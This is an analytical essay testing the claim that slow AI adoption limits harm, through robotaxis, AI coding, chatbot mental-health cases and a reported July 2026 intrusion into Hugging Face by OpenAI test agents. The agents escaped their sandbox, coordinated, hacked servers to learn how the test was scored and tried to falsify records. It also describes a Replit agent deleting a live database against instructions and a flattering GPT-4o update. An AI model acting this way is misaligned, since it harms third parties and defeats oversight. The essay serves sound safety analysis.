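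Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded more aggressively. In October 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car in San Francisco, and the Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits within weeks, partly because it had misrepresented what happened, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor think losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. This is some of their best evidence that poor safety can stop a technology from spreading, because the suspension followed directly from the injury.

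California has since restricted Waymo as well. Waymo began offering driverless rides on the state's freeways in November 2025, but some of its cars drove into construction zones. It paused freeway rides in May 2026, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Then three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide.

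Waymo says nobody was hurt in the construction zones on that freeway. This is close to how slow adoption is supposed to work. But the first fix failed, as also happened when Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses. Waymo said it had updated the software in all the affected cars by November 2025, but most of the known violations happened after that, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

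A failed fix does more harm when the fleet is growing quickly. Waymo had about one and a half times as many cars in November 2026 as a year earlier. It reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), which would mean doubling about every six months. A fault that took a year to fix would then affect about four times as many cars at the end of the year as at the start. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in a year as the company added cars, even though its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

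But if Waymo's comparison with human drivers is right, its cars have prevented about 840 crashes that would have caused injuries, and growing the fleet faster would probably have prevented more.

Cars that drive themselves under human supervision have spread much more widely than driverless taxis. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to watch the road. In December 2023, eight years after releasing it, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

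California did not require Tesla to take these cars through its stages of driverless testing, because the law treats the person in the driver's seat as the driver. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that a human is still in charge, as with a doctor who asks for a second opinion, but a driver who has stopped paying attention is not supervising the car. Autopilot is therefore hard to reconcile with their statement that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks.

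### AI-written code

Programmers have adopted AI faster than doctors have. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, and by April 2025 he put the share above 30 percent. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

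Both companies sell AI coding tools, and outsiders cannot check these figures. The share of code written by AI can also exaggerate how much of the work AI has taken over. If a programmer who writes 100 lines a day starts adding 300 lines from an AI, the AI's share is 75 percent, although the programmer writes as much as before. Even so, a rise from a few percent to more than 80 percent in little over a year is too large to be due only to how the code is counted.

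Most code is not safety-critical, but an error in widely used software can do serious damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and led hospitals to postpone operations. Nobody blamed AI for that error, but the incident shows that the people who bear the risk of faulty code may have no say in how it is written.

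The main protection is that other people review and test the code before it is used. Pichai said that Google's engineers review AI-generated code before accepting it. This protection could weaken if AI produces code faster than people can check it. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a week and 2 percent are faulty, which makes two faulty changes. If AI lets the team release 300 changes a week, it will release six faulty ones even if its error rate stays the same. It would have to cut its error rate by two-thirds to keep the number at two.

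Evidence on defects suggests that some teams have not managed this. DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals, estimated in 2024 that a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 percent fall in the stability of software delivery, meaning more releases failed or needed repair. Its 2025 survey found that teams using more AI now released software faster, but their releases were still less stable. These are correlations in self-reported data, so AI may not be the cause.

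In 2025, the security company Veracode gave more than 100 language models programming tasks that they could complete securely or insecurely, and 45 percent of the results contained a security flaw. Veracode chose tasks where such flaws were likely, so ordinary code should contain fewer, and models have since improved at programming. The test still shows why code that works also needs a security review.

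Some errors cause harm because nobody reviews an action before the AI takes it. In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. Within days, Replit separated the databases its agents use for development from customers' live ones. It responded quickly because the harm was obvious and the cause was clear.

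In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI's effect on real-world software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. Adoption, their chosen metric, has risen sharply since then, at least at the companies that build AI. Aircraft software must still meet certification standards whether a person or an AI writes it, so this growth does not show that AI has spread quickly in that field. But most other software needs no official approval, even when hospitals and airlines depend on it.

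### Do the legal limits still bind?

Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulation often enforces slow adoption in consequential tasks, citing the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. The FDA's rules bind companies that sell AI for a medical purpose, but they do not stop a doctor from asking a general-purpose chatbot about a patient. Since 2016, American law has also exempted some software that gives doctors recommendations, if the doctors can independently review the reasons for them.

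The AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants or banks use to judge borrowers. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, these requirements were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

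The high-risk duties were therefore not in force when Narayanan and Kapoor cited the Act, and they still are not. They may slow adoption even before they take effect, because a company has little reason to develop a product that it will soon have to redesign. The postponement weakens this effect, but it also gives companies and regulators time to finish the technical standards for compliance.

The delay could also have a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly. The rules' effect will therefore depend on how many employers, banks and hospitals install AI systems before the new dates.

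## Have chatbot harms outrun the response?

If fast adoption removes protection, the effect should be visible with chatbots, because ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people within three years. Using a chatbot requires no licence or prescription, and few people would call it safety-critical. But families have blamed chatbots for suicides, and some users have developed delusions during long conversations with them.

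The table compares three cases. The first public signal is the first widely reported complaint or lawsuit about the product in question.

| | GPT-4o update | Character.AI and minors | ChatGPT and people in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 24–25 April 2025 | September 2022 | November 2022 |
| Users | About 500 million a week | About 20 million a month, of all ages | About 800 million a week by October 2025 |
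| First public signal | 26–27 April 2025 | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| First substantial remedy | 27–29 April 2025 | November 2025 | October 2025 (partial) |
| Growth in users between signal and remedy | Under 1% | No regular figures | About 14% |

### The flattering update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model from May 2024. OpenAI began replacing it with an updated version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also reinforced users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

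Users were complaining by the weekend, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It was gaining perhaps 1.4 million a day, so growth between the complaints and the remedy added little to the harm. Nearly everyone who could receive the update had it before the complaints began, so the harm depended on how many days the update stayed in place. A fault that harmed one in a million of those users each day would harm about 2,000 people in four days and more than 180,000 in a year.

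The fault came from training, in which a model writes many responses, a scoring system rates them, and highly rated responses become more likely. OpenAI made several changes for this update, including a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which often favor agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

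OpenAI had first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

A small trial gives little warning of a harm that people enjoy. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran experiments with about 1,600 people. Those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers higher and were more willing to use the model again. Releasing such a model more slowly would limit how many people it affected, but the early users might recommend it to their friends.

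### Suicides, lawsuits and "AI psychosis"

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024 after becoming deeply attached to one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the company failed to prevent an unhealthy relationship or to respond properly when he mentioned self-harm, according to Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

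Another user, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado, died in 2023, as The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* recounts. Her family did not sue until September 2025. As with thalidomide, the injury was obvious but its possible cause was not, because the conversations were private.

Character.AI first responded to Garcia's lawsuit with smaller measures, including messages about a crisis line and a separate model for teenagers. It barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025, thirteen months after she sued. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, settled her case and four others. The Nation reports that neither company admitted liability. Because the cases were settled, no court decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

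OpenAI has not settled its main cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork seven months before his death. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames Adam's "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

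Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge grouped 13 such cases for joint handling at the end of January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, based on the plaintiffs' motion. Five of the eight concern deaths. Three of the five people who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48, so protections for minors would not have covered them.

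Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had misled the public about ChatGPT's safety. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that their claims are also unproven. Chat records can show what ChatGPT wrote to someone who later died, but it is much harder to show that the person would have survived without those messages.

Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT gave them "AI psychosis", an informal name, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. One suggested mechanism is that a person raises a strange idea, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the person returns more confident in it. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege this happened to them over several months, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

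Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that such effects surprised most observers. People had expected chatbots to affect mental health, mainly by analogy with social media, but predicting what form a harm will take is much harder. Developers have trouble designing a test for a harm without knowing its form.

### What 0.15 percent of users can show

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these shares to about 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million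 people a week with signs of possible suicidal planning or intent and 560,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

These numbers do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and those who have them may turn to one because it is free, private and available at any hour. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was planning for six weeks of that year, about 0.16 percent of adults would be planning suicide in an average week, which is almost exactly OpenAI's figure.

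The match is partly luck, since the six weeks are invented and ChatGPT's users are not a representative sample of American adults. Many people who plan suicide would never mention it to a chatbot. Still, a figure of this size could arise even if ChatGPT had no effect.

Detection errors add to the uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 people in a million are at risk. A system that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 600 others will report 1,500 people, or 0.15 percent of the million, and 40 percent of those reports will be false. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases.

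To find out whether chatbots cause harm, researchers need to compare similar people who differ in their chatbot use. Cathy Fang and colleagues came closer to this in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), which randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks, but had no group without a chatbot. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

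In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (2026), the Danish researchers Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the medical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for signs of harm from chatbots. They found a few dozen patients whose chatbot use might have made their condition worse, often by strengthening delusions. The records miss cases where nobody asked about chatbots, and they can't show how a patient would have fared without them.

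Chatbots can also help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a chatbot built for therapy with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression and anxiety improved more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ChatGPT use, but it does mean that keeping distressed people away from all chatbots could also do harm.

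The evidence so far makes it plausible that chatbots worsen some people's delusions or suicidal thoughts, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many people are affected. Rapid deployment makes this harder to estimate because when everyone receives a new model in the same week, there is no similar group without it for comparison. Researchers also had this problem with leaded petrol.

OpenAI's figure is more useful for showing how many people could be harmed. If ChatGPT made things worse for one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people, that would be 1,200 people a week.

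### How quickly did companies and governments respond?

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced changes for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that they included more protection for teenagers and sending conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI said followed safety guidelines more consistently. In October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's main model and estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines had become 65 to 80 percent less common in sensitive conversations. The estimate covers only what the model writes, so it doesn't show how many fewer people came to harm.

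Two months from lawsuit to remedy is fast by the standards of cars or X-rays, and ChatGPT's weekly users grew only from about 700 million to 800 million in that time. But the delay could also be measured from October 2024, when Garcia's lawsuit publicised the danger of chatbots. ChatGPT had about 250 million weekly users then, so use more than tripled before OpenAI's October 2025 update. Earlier still, in March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported a man's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on another app, Chai.

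OpenAI was already training its models to direct suicidal users to crisis lines. But it has acknowledged that this training can become less reliable in very long conversations, which lonely users are likely to have.

OpenAI took much longer to withdraw GPT-4o altogether than to withdraw the April update. It removed the model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It finally removed the model from the consumer app on 13 February 2026. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, had died the day before. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medication, a claim that OpenAI has yet to answer in court, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Collingridge warned that people come to depend on a technology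 before its dangers are clear. Within about fifteen months of GPT-4o's release, enough users had become attached to it that their protests reversed its removal.

The newer safeguards may not be enough either. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents say he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and that it alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the watchdog group Common Sense Media has since found that some of its protections do not work as intended, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

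Legislators also moved quickly. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's followed in January 2026, fifteen months after Garcia sued. California requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, then at least every three hours they must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

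China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required a person to take over a conversation when a user explicitly mentioned suicide, and a guardian to consent before a minor could use a chatbot for emotional companionship.

Social media took much longer to reach this point. Instagram launched in 2010. In March 2026, a California jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay damages to a woman who said their addictive design had harmed her as a child. That August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children. Lawyers and legislators dealing with chatbots could build on that experience, much as countries that adopted cars late could copy seat belts and traffic signals.

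### Can quick fixes replace gradual deployment?

A developer that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user at once, whereas old cars stay on the road for years after a new safety standard, and a drug company cannot retrieve pills that patients have already taken. This ability to change a chatbot for everyone is the best reason to think that AI can spread faster than earlier technologies without doing more harm. The argument does not apply to models that people have downloaded, because the developer can't take those back.

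Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that widely expected risks such as election manipulation had not materialised. That is also reassuring, though less so in light of later research. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to chatbots that argued for a presidential candidate before the 2024 election. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. However, the participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas a campaign would have to get voters to start one. The study shows that chatbots can change political preferences, but it doesn't show that they have decided an election.

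Even if the harm never appears, that would not mean anyone had responded quickly, because the harm may just have been less likely than people feared.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI has removed the buffer of gradual deployment, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because people take time to change their behaviour. That may be right for economic effects, where workplaces may have to reorganise first, but a teenager can confide in a chatbot on the first evening of using it.

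Time spent with a technology does not always teach people how to use it safely. According to his family, Mathias Habib had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for homework and hobbies, before he began discussing philosophy with it. Experience with homework questions does little to prepare people for a different kind of conversation. OpenAI said in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a change that did not require anyone to adopt a new product.

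Because social effects are hard to foresee, Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions to focus on noticing and correcting them quickly. This worked fairly well for the April update, because anyone who read a few replies could see the fault, but it worked badly for people in crisis, because their conversations were private and their deaths had many possible causes. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning until almost three years after ChatGPT's launch, although its own systems handled the conversations.

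Fast remedies therefore make up for the time that slow adoption once provided only when someone recognises the harm quickly and the company is willing to act. Character.AI took thirteen months after Garcia's lawsuit to bar minors from open-ended conversations. It needed a way to check users' ages first, but it did not have to rebuild cars or rewire houses.

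## Does slow adoption protect against harm that needs few users?

Each chatbot user runs a small risk, so total harm grows with the number of users, and slow adoption would at least keep that number down. Slow adoption protects much less against harm that one person, government or AI system can cause alone.

Suppose a product kills one user in a million each year. With 1,000 users it will probably kill nobody, and with 100 million it will kill about 100 people a year. Suppose another product is safe for its users, but one person in a million would use it to kill 1,000 strangers. A random group of 1,000 people would probably not include such a person, but the first 1,000 users are more likely to, because someone who wants a weapon will go looking for it.

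Slow spread also gives less warning in the second case, because the product may do no harm until it kills 1,000 people in one day.

An attacker has to wait for a technology to be deployed but not for it to be widely adopted, because the attack doesn't depend on anyone else using it. If an AI system causes harm while its developer is still testing it, the harm doesn't even require deployment.

### Nuclear weapons

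The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, and American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The only test explosion had taken place three weeks before Hiroshima. The United States was the technology's only user, and estimates of the deaths from the two bombings by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

Nuclear weapons spread slowly after 1945, which limited the number of governments that could start a nuclear war. Eighty years later, only nine countries have them. Suppose each government with nuclear weapons had a one in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war in any year. The yearly risk would be about 0.9 percent with nine such governments, compared with 3 percent with thirty. But even with nine, the chance of a nuclear war over eighty years would be about one in two.

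Nuclear weapons spread slowly partly because enriched uranium is hard to make. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor also credit decades of treaties, inspections and military confrontation. They argue that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. If they are right, the slow spread of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how long only a few actors would have dangerous AI.

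The Manhattan Project also employed about 130,000 people at its peak, so the atomic bomb's only user was a government with enormous resources. Part of the dispute about AI is whether it could let a much smaller group do comparable harm.

### Do the risks of AI begin with deployment?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on slow adoption for most of their safety argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Citing slow adoption as a reason not to fear an AI-assisted attack therefore goes further than they do.

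They think the risks of AI arise mainly when someone deploys it, not while a developer is building it. They also expect a system to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. They write that ignoring traffic laws or trying to steal the paperclips would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign".

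They want the main defences against misuse to lie outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can catch a fraudulent message whoever wrote it. They expect the same kind of defence to help against *misalignment*, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user.

Setting military AI aside, they compare AI accidents to nuclear power station accidents, not to nuclear weapons. An accident at a power station mostly harms people nearby, which gives a country a reason to be careful. That reason is weaker when an AI system can damage computers on another continent.

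By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were saying explicitly that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these tools mainly helped defenders, who have better access to their own systems and could fix the flaws they found.

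*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), prompted that essay. According to the essay, Thompson shares its view that AI's economic effects will be slow but is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological attacks.

The risk of biological attacks is hard to judge because there have been so few. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempt to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 failed. In 2001, however, anthrax sent through the American post killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the person responsible was a single government scientist, who already had the skill and equipment. The added danger from AI depends on how much of that skill it can supply to someone who lacks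 it, which has little to do with how widely businesses use AI.

Other critics think a few powerful adopters matter more than the general public. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. In the scenario it defends, the important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can start using its own new model as soon as it works, without waiting for customers or, in most cases, a regulator. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025.

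### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that can take a series of actions, such as running programs, towards a goal with little human direction.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that it did not intend to release was mainly responsible. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways around both restrictions.

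METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had been given tasks that mistakes in the test made impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, and some joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment. The attack could not have improved their scores, because they had already worked out the answers and were trying to get around a check that OpenAI had not included.

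The message board spread among the agents much as a technology spreads by contact. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours of the first message, and about 1,200 within five days, doubling roughly once a day. Part of the growth came from OpenAI starting more agents, and nobody outside the company had to adopt anything.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or services. Scientific American described the damage disclosed at the time as limited.

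Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and another gained unintended internet access on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. The security alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and nearly ten weeks after the first message.

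Wijk and colleagues confirm only part of this history. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the account of training in May and June comes from OpenAI alone. They also had to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts with AI tools that they say are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

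Other developers had similar problems. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models attacked other organisations' systems, and that Meta disclosed one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 also attacked a real target during safety tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds two more OpenAI cases, involving the software repository RubyGems in May and an Australian government health portal in June.

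### A security failure or a new kind of danger?

Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that the July intrusion was a familiar kind of security failure. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, they say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier also calls it a major security failure, though one with real implications. Olson (2026) argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that descriptions of an AI "civilization" or "conspiracy" distract from what people at OpenAI failed to do.

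OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, which gives this view some support. If so, the danger came from running the models without protections that customers would have had. But the claim about the safeguards is OpenAI's own judgement, made after it knew what had happened.

In 1988 a program released by one graduate student, Robert Morris, infected about 6,000 computers, or roughly a tenth of the internet. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* argues that this accident helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks, and that the Hugging Face intrusion could do the same. The Morris worm needed only one user to cause harm, and institutions could learn from it partly because the damage was bearable.

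The critics have a good reply to the claim that risks begin with deployment. The model mainly responsible for the intrusion had no outside users and was never meant to have any. Even if OpenAI "deployed" it by letting it run on connected computers, that kind of deployment involves no public adoption, so slow adoption cannot make it safer.

The incident also counts against the idea that systems will first prove themselves in low-stakes settings. OpenAI's test was supposed to be low-stakes, but it became dangerous once the agents got out. A developer has to let a model try to break into computers to learn whether it can, and a more capable model is more likely to escape from the test. After the early misbehaviour, OpenAI fixed part of the problem in early July and then restarted the tests, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected the paperclip robot to be shut down immediately.

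One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the intrusion a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI's agents left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, which a more careful system might not do. The agents had already looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. They succeeded in about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

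The incident shows that a system can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it, but not that it could have done enough damage to threaten a society. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and they did limited damage to computer systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident that AI is easy to control. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI systems without first aligning them with human intentions didn't seem particularly hard and needed no scientific breakthrough. In September 2026 they wrote that controlling agents was an unsolved problem that would require investment in research, practical tools and changes within AI companies. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with what AI can do.

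### Slow adoption of defences

Slow adoption can also increase the danger by slowing the spread of defences. An attacker needs only one working tool, but a software patch protects only the computers that have it installed.

In March 2017 Microsoft released a free patch for a serious flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, a malicious program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which had to cancel thousands of appointments. The hospitals were vulnerable because they had been slower to install the patch than attackers were to use a leaked tool that exploited the flaw.

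Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program with a security flaw, and each month half of those still exposed install the patch. If attackers take three months to build a working tool, 1,250 organisations will still be exposed when it is ready. If AI helps them build it in one month, 5,000 will be, four times as many, even though the patch spreads at the same speed.

In practice, patching can be slower than this. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the flaws it tracked in equipment such as firewalls, and that the median fix took 32 days.

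A quick repair may not hold for long, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Its security team opened an incident on 5 July, blocked the route it knew agents had used to gain extra privileges, and had rebuilt the affected service by 8 July. That same day, agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. An outside attacker might have needed longer, because these agents were numerous and already inside OpenAI's systems. But few hospitals or schools could have made even the first repair in three days.

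Defenders may also lack the tools that attackers have. Hugging Face had to use Chinese models against the intruders because OpenAI and Anthropic had restricted what their leading models could do in cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The intruders were running with reduced safeguards, so such restrictions held back the defender more than the attacker.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They estimate that *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind the best closed ones, so defenders would have only months to prepare for a new capability. They recommend helping these organisations find and fix their weaknesses, but they call the US government's record on such work underwhelming.

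Their account of diffusion awkwardly implies that defenses may spread slowly too. A hospital that takes years to change how it uses AI in diagnosis may also take years to adopt better computer security. Its caution protects patients from a faulty diagnostic tool, but the same slow procedures can leave its records and equipment open to attack.

Some defences can avoid this delay. An email provider can improve its filter for all its customers at once, and a browser can update itself overnight. But a defence that spreads this fast can also spread a mistake, as CrowdStrike's faulty security update did in July 2024.

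## Can slowness be imposed when it does not arise by itself?

Very little delays the release of a chatbot update or the use of an AI agent inside its developer's own network. If delay is worthwhile in these cases, someone has to impose it, as governments did with medicines.

Three economic models give different answers about how much delay would be best, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how people discover a danger.

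### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case it does more damage the more powerful it is, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

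Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch once

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which a real danger shows itself, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of what the sector gives up by being stuck. As long as no disaster happens, μ falls and the extra output grows, so every sector eventually switches, starting with the least dangerous.

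In their numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a danger takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop, and the damage would be one to five times their output. If no danger appears, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years and 3 percent after 40. If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, every sector should be using the new one after about 40 years, but if the new one improves by 3.8 percent a year, this takes almost 60.

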